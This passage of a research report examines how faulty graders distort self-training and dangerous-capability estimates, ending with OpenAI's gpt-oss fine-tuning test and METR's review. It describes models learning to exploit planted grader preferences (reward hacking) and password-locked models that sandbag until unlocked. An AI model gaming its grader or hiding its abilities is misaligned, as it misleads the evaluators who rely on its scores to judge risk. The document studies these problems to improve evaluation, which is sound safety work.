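| Conciseness (out of 7) | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Overall quality (out of 7) | 4.91 | 3.89 |

On the factual scale, a score of 5 means one or two incorrect claims, and a score of 3 means three or four. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded including something, and only 9% rewarded avoiding errors or unwanted content. The answers grew to nearly three times their original length. For a given question, answers that satisfied more of the rubric tended to contain more false claims, but not a higher proportion of them. A reader of medical advice might tolerate one more error in a longer answer, but one more error can make a procedure fail.

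Language models wrote the training rubrics, so experts might have written better ones. The trained model's factual score also fell on HealthBench questions, but by less, from 4.78 to 4.36. The questions themselves are a more likely reason for the smaller drop than HealthBench's more balanced criteria, which Mahmoud and colleagues say are consistent with the smaller effects. The HealthBench rubrics were used in neither the training nor the factual ratings, so they can't explain this result.

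The researchers also propose a way to decide when to stop training that doesn't require a panel. They have the model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measure how likely it would be to write the same answers without the rubric. In every run, this measure peaked within 100 training steps of the peak in the panel's score. But it can't be used to find what the rubric leaves out, because the target is the model's own rubric-guided answers.

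### Planted preferences in a grader

The panel was only a stand-in for the truth, agreeing with human experts about as well as experts usually agree with one another. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) made a cleaner comparison in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* by planting the grader's faults themselves. One model scored each answer against the rubric from 0 to 1, and another added 0.5 whenever the answer had a feature they had chosen to reward, such as certain words or self-praise. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on the combined score and tracked the two parts separately.

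They tried four features on each of two sets of tasks, and the model learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight cases. The HealthBench results show how differently the features behaved:

| Planted preference | Step when exploitation began | HealthBench score after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 47.4 |
| Certain words | 91 | 44.4 |
| Reassuring tone | 68 | 43.2 |
| Self-praise | 460 | 36.1 |

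The untrained model scored 42.8, so a preference for certain words or a reassuring tone hid much of the improvement, and a preference for self-praise made the model worse. Early in training, self-praise was more common in bad answers than in good ones, and Wang and colleagues think this is why the model took so long to exploit the preference for it. That preference also did the most damage on both sets of tasks, which fits Egashira and colleagues' finding that features of bad answers can cause a collapse. An evaluator who checked for exploitation only in the first few hundred steps would have missed this case.

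Two of the researchers re-scored a sample of answers by hand, and their scores differed from the grader's by 0.095 on average. They used the same rubric, so this is evidence that the grader is accurate but not that the rubric is complete.

Wang and colleagues also gave an AI agent the training logs without the separate scores. The agent found roughly when exploitation began in all six cases, while a simpler monitor that read a few answers at fixed intervals missed three. The agent could compare early and late answers and count repeated phrases, but a wrong quantity in a fluent procedure would leave no such pattern.

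### What the remedies cost

Researchers can test a rubric, like a judge, by planting mistakes in answers. Farrow and colleagues had a model plant 13 kinds of medical error without seeing the rubrics. The altered answers often kept their original scores, and in one example a hundredfold error in a dose did not change the score. Clinicians reviewed a sample and judged in 80.3% of reviews that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment, but the two who reviewed each error agreed only 69.2% of the time. Some of the planted errors may therefore have been too minor to deserve a lower score.

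Rubrics caught errors best when a criterion checked the fact in question. When Farrow and colleagues removed the fact-checking criteria from a specific rubric, the share of difficult pairs in which the true and false answers tied rose from 3.6% to 39%. Criteria added for known types of error improved detection but also flagged some of the original answers.

The problem also occurs outside medicine. *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026) planted seven errors, one at a time, in a project on earthquake data. Only invented data substantially lowered the grade, while a false headline finding did not. In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026), a keyword rubric for chemistry answers missed about nine in ten planted mistakes.

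A specialist's first few hours are probably best spent listing the mistakes that would ruin a procedure. Any of these fatal errors sets the score to zero. *Grading Open-Text Legal Answers, from Law School Exams to Trustworthy Rubric Judges* (2026) recommends defining such errors before grading begins and giving alternative solutions their own criteria. Without those criteria, a fatal-error rule may reject a valid method that the specialist didn't foresee.

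Planted-mistake tests can then show whether the grader applies those rules. Both remedies take expert time for each rubric, but not for each answer. However, planting mistakes in a hazardous procedure requires starting with a correct version. That version is dangerous to write, and nobody can confirm it by experiment. Testing a similar rubric for a harmless procedure avoids both problems, but it won't show what the hazardous rubric omits.

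Blind double scoring, in which two experts grade the same answer without seeing each other's verdicts, takes far more expert time. *ClinConsensus* (2026) compared a group of 90 physicians with a group of 45 on 82,500 decisions about 2,750 answers. If each answer had 12 criteria and each decision took one minute, two experts would need a total of 4,800 hours to score the 12,000 answers in Zhou and colleagues' round of self-training, or more than two years of full-time work for one person.

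Spot checks take far less expert time. At the same pace, two experts would need about 20 hours in total to score fifty answers that a model grader had accepted. Their disagreements would show where the rubric is unclear, though both could still make the same mistake.

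## From filtered training to a capability estimate

After a self-training run, the evaluator has to infer the model's capability from its score. A faulty grader can make that estimate too high or too low, depending on whether it chose the training answers or scored the trained model.

### Which way each error pushes the estimate

When the filter accepts wrong answers, the model trains on mistakes and usually improves less than it could have, so the evaluator underestimates the model's capability even with a perfect final scorer. The same error in the final scorer makes the evaluator overestimate capability, because failures are counted as successes.

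| Role of the grader | False acceptances | False rejections |
|---|---|---|
| Filter | Training is weaker, so the estimate tends to be too low | Hard problems may drop out of training, so the estimate may be too low |
| Final scorer | The estimate is too high | The estimate is too low |

Underestimating a model's capability is more dangerous than overestimating it, because the developer may release the model without safeguards it needs. An overestimate may lead the developer to add unnecessary safeguards.

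When the same grader filters the training data and scores the trained model, its errors can both weaken the training and inflate the score. Suppose a model solves 10% of problems before training, and training with an accurate filter would have raised this to 50%. The evaluator's grader accepts 90% of right answers (T = 0.9) and 20% of wrong ones (F = 0.2), and training on the answers it accepts raises the success rate only to 30%. When the same grader scores the trained model, it accepts 27 of the 30 right answers and 14 of the 70 wrong ones in every 100, for a score of 41%. This is 11 points above the trained model's true success rate and 9 points below the 50% that accurate filtering would have achieved.

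The errors can also cancel out by chance. If the model had learned to exploit the grader and F had risen to 0.35, the score would be 51.5%, which is almost the right figure for what good training could draw out.

The same grader can also overstate a model's level while understating its improvement. If the grader's error rates stay constant, the measured gain equals the true gain multiplied by T − F, which is 0.7 here. In the example, the grader would have given the untrained model 27%, so the measured gain is 14 points when the true gain was 20.

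### Correcting the final score

Epidemiologists face the same problem when they use an imperfect test to estimate how common a disease is. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction in 1978, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language models that grade answers. The share of answers that a grader accepts is:

observed rate = true rate × T + (1 − true rate) × F

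Solving for the true rate gives the Rogan–Gladen correction:

true rate = (observed rate − F) / (T − F)

If the grader accepts 40% of answers, with T = 0.9 and F = 0.2, the true rate is 0.2 / 0.7, or 29%.

Lee and colleagues show that the raw score is too high when the true rate is below F / (F + 1 − T) and too low when it is above. For this grader that threshold is 67%, so the raw score will usually be too high on a hazardous task that the model rarely gets right.

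Even a good grader's results need correcting when successes are rare. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compares human and AI reviews of scientific papers, using a language model to decide whether two reviewers made the same criticism. That model recognised 87.1% of true matches and wrongly reported a match in 3.2% of other cases. At those rates, an observed match rate of 20% stays at 20% after correction, but an observed 5% falls to about 2%. The paper gives both raw and corrected figures, so readers can see how much the correction changes them.

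The correction also magnifies random error, because it divides by T − F. If the grader accepts 40% of 200 answers, the standard error is 3.5 percentage points before correction and 4.9 after it. With a weaker grader whose T − F is 0.2, the standard error after correction would be 17 points.

These figures hold only if the evaluator knows T and F exactly. Suppose the evaluator instead estimates them by running the grader on 50 right answers and 50 wrong ones, and the grader accepts 45 of the right answers and 10 of the wrong ones. The standard error of the corrected rate rises to 7.8 points, and the 95% interval that Lee and colleagues recommend runs from 11% to 43%. Most of the added uncertainty comes from F, because most of the model's answers are wrong. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling a small pilot set first, then using the rest of the labelling budget on whichever kind of answer contributes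 more uncertainty.

With very few labels, the correction can produce impossible rates. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), one of the two error rates for a film dataset was estimated from three labelled examples, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero.

The correction also fails when the grader misses everything it should detect. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a grader that flagged no defects in a batch where human reviewers confirmed 23. No formula can recover the true rate from a grader that gives every case the same verdict. A grader that refused to grade any complete answer to a hazardous task would create the same problem.

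### When training changes the error rates

An observed success rate of 40% corresponds to a true rate of 29% if F is 0.2. If training has taught the model to exploit the grader and raised F to 0.35, the same observed rate corresponds to a true rate of 9%.

Using old error rates can even make a decline look like an improvement. Suppose the grader accepted 30% of the model's answers before training, which gives a success rate of 14% after correcting for the grader's errors. An evaluator who still used the old error rates after training would conclude that the success rate had risen from 14% to 29%, when it had fallen to 9% according to the new error rates.

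Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a similar reversal between two models. On biology questions with known answers, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but one judge's raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind Qwen. When Fiedler corrected both scores using the same error rates, the false deficit grew to 33 points (95% interval 19 to 49). The judge could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones (T − F was 0.09) but did better with Qwen's (0.38).

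Measuring error rates separately for each model removed the false confidence, but the interval was then too wide to show which model was ahead. It ran from a 64-point deficit for Gemma to a 53-point lead.

Fiedler compared two different models, not one model before and after training. But self-training seems at least as likely as a switch between models to change a grader's error rates, because the model learns from that grader's verdicts. The evaluator should therefore measure T and F again on the trained model's answers.

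Fiedler also recommends reporting how much T − F differs between the two sets of answers, with a confidence interval. If the interval excludes zero, the evaluator shouldn't use the same error rates for both sets. An interval that includes zero doesn't establish that sharing the rates is safe. On mathematics questions, the interval for the same judge included zero, but correcting both sets with shared rates turned a true difference of 0.3 points into a false deficit of 8.9.

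### Adding a few expert verdicts

An evaluator can also correct a score without estimating T and F. *Prediction-powered inference* combines many automated scores with a few expert ones. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, take the average automated score on a large set and subtract the average error that experts find on a small one:

estimate = average automated score − average (automated score − expert score)

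Suppose the grader accepts 400 of 1,000 answers, or 40%. Experts then read another 100, chosen at random, and judge 30 of them right. The grader accepts 27 of those 30 and 14 of the other 70, for a total of 41%, which is 11 points higher than the experts' figure. Subtracting those 11 points from the original 40% gives an estimate of 29% for the model's accuracy.

A later version adds a weight that controls how much the estimate relies on the automated scores. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that, with a suitable weight, the estimate is at least as precise as one based on the expert verdicts alone. In this example the best weight is about 0.55.

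| Method | Estimate | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 expert verdicts alone | 30% | 4.6 |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 29% | 5.8 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 29% | 4.3 |
| Prediction-powered inference with the best weight | 29% | 3.6 |

The weighted version is about as precise as 160 expert verdicts alone would be. The Rogan–Gladen correction is less precise than ignoring the grader, because it uses the expert verdicts only to estimate error rates. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove that prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction in large samples. Lee and colleagues tested seven model judges on people's preferences between chatbot answers, and human verdicts alone would have been more precise than the Rogan–Gladen correction with any of the seven.

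A poor grader saves little expert time under any method. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for how many expert verdicts a study needs, and when the automated scores are uninformative, that number is the same as with no grader. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) cautions that fitting the weight to a few labels can add substantial variability.

The two methods also make different assumptions. Basic prediction-powered inference needs the experts' sample to resemble the answers in the large set. Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan–Gladen correction still works when the share of right answers differs between the two sets, as long as T and F stay the same. If an evaluator measures a grader's error rates on a harmless task where half the answers work, then applies them to a hazardous task where few do, only the Rogan–Gladen correction has a chance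 of being right, and it still needs T and F to be the same on both tasks.

Neither method can correct the experts' mistakes. Suppose 20% of the answers to a hazardous task would work, and the experts recognise all of these but also accept a tenth of the answers that would fail. The estimate from prediction-powered inference would then converge on 28%. If the experts read more answers, the evaluator would become more confident in that wrong figure.

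### "We trained it hard and it still failed"

If the corrected score is still low after training, the evaluator may conclude that the model lacks the capability. The full argument has five premises:

1. If the model had the capability, it would produce some right answers when sampled.
2. The filter would then accept enough right answers, and few enough wrong ones, for training to work.
3. Training would continue for long enough to make right answers common.
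4. The final scorer would recognise those answers.
5. The trained model's score stayed low.

If all five are true, the model lacks the capability. But the evaluator directly observes only the fifth.

A bad filter violates the second premise. For example, Egashira and colleagues' "python" grader left a model almost unable to do sums that it learned to do well with an accurate grader. An evaluator who saw only the first result and trusted the grader would have concluded that the model could not learn arithmetic. Even a fairly accurate filter accepts mostly wrong answers when right ones are rare, and training may then achieve little.

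The first premise fails when the model produces too few right answers to learn from. Rad and colleagues point out that training can make a model use the working approaches it already samples more often, but if none of them works, there is nothing to reinforce, even with perfect verdicts. They connect this with an earlier finding that such training mainly raises first-attempt scores and can reduce the number of problems a model solves within many attempts.

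In a real run, a problem the model rarely solves can have the same effect as one it can't solve. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, eight samples have less than a 1% chance of including a success. The evaluator would need about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing one. Training could in principle amplify this ability, but a typical run would probably never find it.

Greenblatt and colleagues produced failures of this kind in 2024 with password-locked models, whose hidden ability the researchers could confirm by supplying the password. In each of 50 rounds of expert iteration, a form of self-training, the locked model wrote 640 answers, and the researchers trained it on 64 of the best, judged by whether they were correct. This recovered most of the hidden ability in programming and in explaining faults in code. It worked much less well on mathematics when the locked model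 imitated a very weak one, because that model found too few right answers. When the locked model instead produced random text, training could not get started. In these cases the ability was there and the filter made no mistakes, so it would have been wrong to conclude from the failed training that the model lacked the ability.

Training can also end too soon, which breaks the third premise. With accurate verdicts, Rad and colleagues' equation has an exact solution, so it is possible to compare how long different models would take to reach a 50% success rate:

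| Success rate at the start | Training time to reach 50%, relative to a start at 25% |
|---|---|
| 25% | 1 |
| 5% | 3.6 |
| 1% | 8.5 |
| 0.1% | 27 |

These ratios are a rough guide because they come from an idealised model with unlimited samples. A faulty grader would add to the delay. Still, an evaluator who chose a run's length based on experience with moderately difficult tasks could easily stop too early on a very difficult one.

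The fourth premise is easier to check because experts can read a sample of the answers that the final scorer rejected. If they find good answers in the sample, the low score is partly due to the scorer's mistakes.

Even if every premise holds, the conclusion covers only the capabilities this kind of training can draw out. Greenblatt and colleagues note that fine-tuning tests don't measure what a model could gain from software tools or from a training run large enough to teach it new abilities.

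### Rehearsing on a task with known answers

Failed training is stronger evidence that a model lacks an ability if the same procedure has found abilities that were present. An evaluator can test this by trying the procedure on a harmless task with known answers, such as programming.

The rehearsal needs two training runs from the same starting model. The first uses accurate verdicts. In the second, the evaluator deliberately degrades the filter until its errors resemble those of the stand-in for the hazardous task. An accurate scorer then measures both results, and the evaluator calculates how much of the possible gain survived:

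share recovered = (score with the degraded filter − starting score) / (score with accurate verdicts − starting score)

Two earlier experiments suggest how much this share can vary. When Qi and colleagues' small model graded its own answers to logic puzzles, it recovered 62% of the gain possible with true solutions. In Zhou and colleagues' programming experiment, a training set in which only a quarter of the programs were correct recovered 26%.

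Suppose a model's corrected score on a hazardous task rises from 5% to 9% after training. If the filter recovered 62% of the possible gain, training with accurate verdicts might have raised the score to about 11%. If it recovered 26%, the score might have reached about 20%. If the rehearsal recovered almost none of the gain, a failure on the hazardous task would provide very little evidence about the model's capability.

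The degraded filter has to make realistic mistakes. Rad and colleagues ran a similar test by adding random errors to the verdicts on Python programs, but models can't learn to exploit random errors. A harder and more useful test would copy the faults that planted mistakes have revealed in the real grader. If that grader tends to miss a single wrong quantity, for example, the degraded filter could accept programs with a single wrong constant.

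The rehearsal task's starting success rate should also match the hazardous task's, since a filter that works well when half the answers are right may fail when only 1% are. The evaluator can only estimate the hazardous task's rate using the imperfect grader, so rehearsing at several rates is safer.

A rehearsal with accurate verdicts shows what good training can achieve, which may still be less than the model's full ability. A password-locked model provides a separate target, its score when given the password. An evaluator could lock a model on a harmless task, run the loop with the degraded filter and measure how much of the locked ability comes back. Greenblatt and colleagues ran this kind of test only with accurate verdicts, so their results show roughly what self-training can recover with a perfect filter.

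Their results may also be too optimistic about ordinary models. The researchers had trained the weak model to imitate good answers before the locked model learned to copy it, which gave the locked model a better starting point than an ordinary model might have. Small models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock as those locked later. These experiments all date from 2024 and used models of about 7 billion parameters or fewer, so an evaluator would need to repeat them on a current model.

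The most serious objection to rehearsal is that nobody can check whether the hazardous task behaves like the harmless one. Rehearsing on several unrelated harmless tasks would at least show how much the recovered share of capability varies. If it varies widely, the evaluator should use the lowest share to judge how much capability the hazardous run might have missed.

### What one correct demonstration achieved

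Good demonstrations can make up for a weak starting point. Greenblatt and colleagues found that reinforcement learning often needed fewer steps if the model first trained on demonstrations of middling quality. But training on those demonstrations alone left the model well below its hidden ability. They argue that this weakens a conclusion Anthropic drew in 2024, when it tested Claude 3 for dangerous biological and cyber capabilities after training it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude model.

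The UK AI Security Institute's auditing games, run with FAR.AI and Anthropic, show how much a single good demonstration can help. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* describes how one team prepared five models, two of which performed below their ability on some tests unless they were given a password. A second team had to identify those two. It classified one of the five models correctly without training them, and two with training.

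Training was much better at recovering hidden ability than at identifying which models had hidden it. For each test, the researchers took one correct answer from a stronger model, trained the suspect model on it many times and kept the version that scored best. Both models that had hidden their ability recovered all of it.

The recovered score could also exceed what the model had hidden. On a hacking exercise, one of these models gained about 35 points from a single demonstration, while the password restored only 13. Two models that had no hidden ability gained 10 points on other tests. The extra gains could be ordinary ability that poor prompting had missed, or the demonstration could have taught the models something. It clearly did in noughts and crosses, where the opponent always played the same way, so a model could win nearly every game by repeating the moves it had seen.

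An evaluator who only wants to know what a model can do after light training doesn't always need to separate hidden ability from newly taught ability. But the evaluator should rule out memorised moves, because they would fail against any other opponent. The final score should therefore come from problems that the demonstration doesn't solve.

This method is hardest to use on hazardous tasks, because a correct demonstration would be a usable answer to the task and nobody could safely confirm that it was correct. Taylor and Bloom, in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging [paper]*, report that demonstrations of other tasks generally failed to restore performance when a model was underperforming only on selected tests. They call this disappointing, since suitable demonstrations will be hard to obtain for many of the tasks that matter. All the tests in the auditing games had clear correct answers, and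 Taylor and Bloom leave open what to do about tasks that nobody can check.

### What an evaluator should report

An evaluator should publish the raw score, the corrected score and the grader's error rates on the trained model's answers. For the running example, a report could state:

- **Score:** The final scorer accepted 40% of 200 answers. The corrected success rate is 29%, with a 95% interval from 11% to 43%.
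- **Error rates:** After training, the scorer accepted 45 of 50 answers that experts judged right and 10 of 50 that they judged wrong.
- **Training:** Experts found 11 right answers among the 140 that the filter accepted in the first round. In rehearsals on harmless tasks, similar filters recovered between 26% and 62% of the possible gain.
- **Untested assumptions:** Expert verdicts match what would happen in reality, and the rehearsal results carry over to the hazardous task.

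If experts can't label enough answers to estimate the error rates, the evaluator can report bounds on the true success rate instead. For example, if the success signal accepts 90% of correct answers and between 10% and 35% of incorrect ones, an observed success rate of 40% means a true rate between 9% and 38%, before allowing for sampling error.

The interval describes only the model that this run produced. If the assumptions about grading hold, its lower end is a cautious minimum for what an evaluator can get from the model. Its upper end isn't a maximum, because a better filter or a longer run might have produced a more capable model. Claiming a maximum requires evidence from the rehearsals and an argument that the hazardous task resembles them. If the run used a harmless substitute, the evaluator should also list the steps of the hazardous task that nobody tested.

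Suppose the developer had decided in advance that a success rate above 20% would require further safeguards. The corrected estimate is above that threshold, but its interval extends well below it. Fiedler advises evaluators to weaken their claims when the error rates look unreliable, and not to pick the correction that gives the most favourable result. The evaluator therefore couldn't claim to have shown that the model exceeds the threshold, nor could the developer use the result to argue that the model falls below it.

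## OpenAI's test of gpt-oss and METR's review of it

In August 2025, OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss, so anyone could download the model and train it further. Before the release, OpenAI trained it this way itself to estimate how far a skilled attacker could raise its biological and cyber capabilities. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) is probably the fullest public account of a developer training a leading model for this purpose.

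OpenAI wanted to know whether an attacker could bring the larger of the two gpt-oss models up to "High" capability under the Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities. In biology, a High model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI assumed the attacker knew how to train models and could spend at least a million dollars on computing time, but couldn't build a model like gpt-oss from scratch.

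### Rewards instead of a filter

OpenAI used reinforcement learning, so rejected answers also influenced the model, unlike in filtered self-training. But as in self-training, the model wrote its own attempts, judgments from outside the model determined what it learned from them, and separate tests measured the result.

The biology training gave the model practice on biology questions, but it also made the model better at searching the web and stopped it from refusing hazardous questions. A higher score afterwards could come from any of these three changes, which makes the results harder to interpret.

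For biology, the success signal came mostly from harmless questions with known answers. Early experiments showed that the model trailed experts most at finding errors in laboratory procedures, so Wallace and colleagues also had o3, an earlier OpenAI model, insert mistakes into published procedures, then trained gpt-oss to identify them. Nobody had to carry out a procedure, but the signal depended on the quality of o3's mistakes. Since o3 was worse than experts at this kind of task, it may have planted mistakes that differ from the ones that matter in a laboratory. Wallace and colleagues don't report how many of the planted mistakes experts checked.

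In cyber, the model worked in a terminal on capture-the-flag challenges, and the success signal was the captured flag.

### Separate challenges for training, stopping and scoring

Wallace and colleagues divided the cyber challenges into three groups:

- **Training:** 264 challenges, made up of high-school, college-level and uncategorised ones.
- **Early stopping:** Cybench, a public set of challenges, minus a few that overlapped with the other groups.
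- **Final score:** professional-level challenges that played no part in training or stopping.

Wallace and colleagues don't report the trained model's results on the training challenges, because it could have memorised the solutions. They separate the other two groups because choosing the version of a model that does best on a set of challenges inflates its score on that set. Suppose an evaluator saves 20 versions during training and picks the one that does best on 40 challenges. If every version has a 30% chance of solving each challenge, the best of the 20 will still score about 44% on average, purely by luck. It will average only 30% on new challenges, so reporting the score used to choose it would overstate its ability by about 14 points.

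Web access created another risk, because people publish solutions to these challenges. Wallace and colleagues blocked sites that hosted solutions or source code, along with any page that contained the correct flag. They saw no cheating through the browser. But the professional challenges were public, so the original model's training data might have included some solutions.

The separation between practice and test material was less strict in biology. Wallace and colleagues scored the model on questions it had not practised, but some of the practice material came from the people who made the final tests. Familiarity with their style could have raised the score a little.

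### Biology: level with experts on facts, behind them on procedures

The two tests of laboratory troubleshooting deserve the most attention. For ProtocolQA, OpenAI rewrote 108 multiple-choice questions as short-answer questions. Each question contains a common published procedure with a serious error added, and a description of what went wrong in the laboratory. The model has to propose a fix, and another language model, GPT-4o, grades its answer.

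OpenAI built TroubleshootingBench for this study because models may already know published procedures. Scientists wrote out 52 procedures that they had used themselves and that were not online. They wrote three questions about each, based on realistic mistakes. Twelve experts with doctorates answered one question per procedure, and their 80th-percentile score was 36.4%.

The test has only 52 questions. An expert or a model with a true success rate of 36.4% could easily score 13 percentage points higher or lower, so a narrow pass or fail means little.

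The comparison below combines the paper's results with expert scores from *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*, which covers a slightly later version of the model.

| Test | Trained gpt-oss and o3 | Trained gpt-oss and other open models | Trained gpt-oss and experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hands-on knowledge, multiple choice | One point above o3 | Level with Kimi K2 | Above the 80th-percentile expert (63%), below the experts' most common answers (80%) |
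| Long written answers | Below o3 | No clear difference | Above the approximate expert score (20%) |
| ProtocolQA | Below o3 | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 | Below 54% |
| TroubleshootingBench | Below o3 | Clearly above | Below 36.4% |

It is not entirely clear what the 54% for ProtocolQA represents. Wallace and colleagues call it the score of the 80th-percentile expert, while the model card calls it the experts' consensus score and gives a median of 42%. The models scored below both figures, so the discrepancy doesn't change the result, but it would matter for a model that scored between them, at 48% for example.

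SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests. On average, the trained model did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web access.

The comparison with other open models favours gpt-oss, because Wallace and colleagues did not train the other models or give them the same tools. An attacker could do both. The true lead of gpt-oss is therefore probably smaller than the measured one, which supports OpenAI's view that releasing gpt-oss would add little to what attackers could already obtain.

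Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to web browsing and to the model no longer refusing. The released model, for example, scored zero on the long written answers because it declined to answer. The practice with planted mistakes was meant to close the gap on laboratory procedures, but the model was still behind the experts afterwards. No experiment measured the effect of that practice separately.

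Majority voting didn't help either. Wallace and colleagues had the model answer each question on hands-on knowledge many times and took the most common answer, but the score did not rise with the number of votes. The model apparently made the same mistakes repeatedly, which voting can't correct. If an evaluator had kept only the answers that agreed with each other, those answers would have been right about as often as unfiltered ones.

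### Cyber: a clean signal and almost no gain

Training seemed to raise the score on professional challenges slightly, but the change was within the margin of error. In the model card, the trained model scored three points below o3.

Neither model solved any of OpenAI's five cyber ranges without help. Wallace and colleagues imply that the models had some successes when given hints, but the model card reports none.

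The zeros are weaker evidence than they look. OpenAI's main measure was success within 12 tries, and according to the card, it ran 30 trials of each test. No successes in 30 trials is compatible with a true success rate of up to 9.5% per attempt, and a model with that rate would have about a 70% chance of succeeding at least once in 12 tries.

Wallace and colleagues looked into why the training achieved so little. The two changes that helped most in biology did little in cyber, because the original model already attempted every challenge and browsing was rarely useful. According to a model that classified the attempts, gpt-oss didn't try to browse in 74% of them and found something that helped in only 4%. Most failures came from mistakes that had little to do with hacking. gpt-oss misjudged how long commands would take, misused its tools, dropped promising approaches too early, or gave up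 and guessed. OpenAI had already trained it extensively on general work with tools, so a few hundred hacking challenges were unlikely to fix those habits.

OpenAI also tried something closer to filtered training. A forerunner of o3 attempted some of the training challenges, and OpenAI trained gpt-oss on only the successful attempts. The score of gpt-oss did not improve, even when it first reworded the attempts in its own style. This was not self-training, because the successes came from a stronger model, but it shows that training on filtered attempts can produce no gain even when the filter has almost no false acceptances.

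In another test, gpt-oss generated several next steps at each point and chose the one it rated highest, which helped only slightly. None of these extra methods added more than four points or brought the model up to o3's level.

Repeated attempts were a more promising route for an attacker. To estimate how many a model would need, Wallace and colleagues fitted this curve to its results on the professional challenges:

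success within k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

Here p is the chance of success on one attempt, and α describes how much the attempts resemble one another. The attempts are independent when α is 1, but when it is lower the model tends to repeat its failures, so each new attempt adds less. The fitted curve reaches 75% after 367 attempts.

That number is sensitive to α. If p is 5%, a model needs about 27 attempts to reach 75% when α is 1, but about 730 when α is 0.5. Wallace and colleagues call their estimate naive. They think hundreds of attempts might be practical for someone searching public code for weaknesses, but would probably deter an attacker who has to stay unnoticed on a live system.

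Retrying works in cyberattacks because the attacker can tell which attempt succeeded. But someone with 367 suggested fixes for a failed laboratory procedure would have to test them to find out which ones work.

### What METR asked OpenAI to change

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review its methods. METR (2025) published its account of the review that October. It had read an early draft of the paper, a description of the training tasks, and records of tests on o4-mini, another OpenAI model given the same kind of training. METR did not train or test gpt-oss.

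In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing*, OpenAI (2025) explains that it chose a review over independent testing because few organisations outside the major developers have the equipment and expertise to repeat such training. The reason is fair, but the choice meant that outsiders checked the experiment's design and not its results. OpenAI also limited the review to suggestions it could carry out within 14 working days.

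METR made 17 recommendations and classed six as highly urgent. It concentrated on ProtocolQA because o3 had already beaten the expert scores on the other three biology tests OpenAI was using. OpenAI's decision whether to class a model as High might therefore depend on this one test.

An earlier version of ProtocolQA overstated performance, so OpenAI corrected it and retested all the models. METR doesn't explain what was wrong, but an inflated final score would have made gpt-oss look closer to the experts than it was. The correction made the model look safer, and readers have to trust that the new version doesn't understate performance.

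At METR's suggestion, OpenAI also added the training on planted mistakes, showed how scores changed with more attempts, reported refusals separately from wrong answers and described its imagined attacker more precisely. METR counts these changes and the new ProtocolQA runs as five of its six urgent recommendations.

In the sixth, METR asked for clear criteria for classing a model as High. OpenAI first replied that it makes a holistic judgement based on test results, threat models, safeguards and other evidence. When METR asked again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry. It did not share the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it had registered them, and METR marked the item as only partly addressed.

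Without the thresholds, outsiders can check whether the trained model scored below experts on ProtocolQA, but not whether that score was low enough under OpenAI's rules. They also can't confirm that OpenAI set those rules before it saw the scores.

The published counts of adopted recommendations don't agree. METR writes that OpenAI reported adopting 9 of METR's 17 recommendations, but METR's own table adds up to 8. The model card lists 22 recommendations from all the reviewers, of which OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that reviewers had marked urgent. METR may have mistaken that 9 for a count of its own recommendations. Even then, the totals don't fit, because if 17 of the 22 recommendations and six of the 12 urgent ones were METR's, the other reviewers would have made only five recommendations, six of them urgent. OpenAI may have merged or split some items.

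One reviewer wanted OpenAI to drop ProtocolQA from its criteria because it covers real troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI kept it, saying it gave information no other test did.

METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its account before publication. METR says this didn't change its conclusions. At OpenAI's request, it did remove one passage, which compared the discussion of the thresholds in the draft and published papers.

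### Which conclusions the signals support

The cyber result has the best evidence behind it, provided it is read narrowly. Capturing a flag is a reliable sign of success, and the final challenges were separate from those used to train the model and decide when to stop training. OpenAI can say with some confidence that training on a few hundred challenges added little to this model's score, but it has much less reason to claim that an attacker could not have done better. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training set contained no previously unknown real-world weaknesses and that their software for running the model was basic.

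The finding that trained gpt-oss was generally weaker than o3 in biology is also fairly sound. The same graders scored both models. If gpt-oss had learned to exploit a grader, its score would have been inflated, so exploitation can't explain why it scored lower than o3. Graders rejecting correct answers could explain the gap only if this affected gpt-oss more than o3.

Comparing a model with experts requires more trust in the grader, because the comparison is valid only if GPT-4o graded the scientists' answers as strictly as the model's. All these tests are also harmless substitutes for tasks that nobody tried, and they have the same limits as any such substitute.

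The "worst case" claim has the weakest support. It relies on the argument from failed training, and Wallace and colleagues report no test in which the same procedure recovered an ability they knew a model had. They list several reasons they may have fallen short, including that their training sets were small and that they didn't try to restore biological knowledge OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. The filtering seems to have mattered little, because gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, which had seen roughly twice as much biological material.

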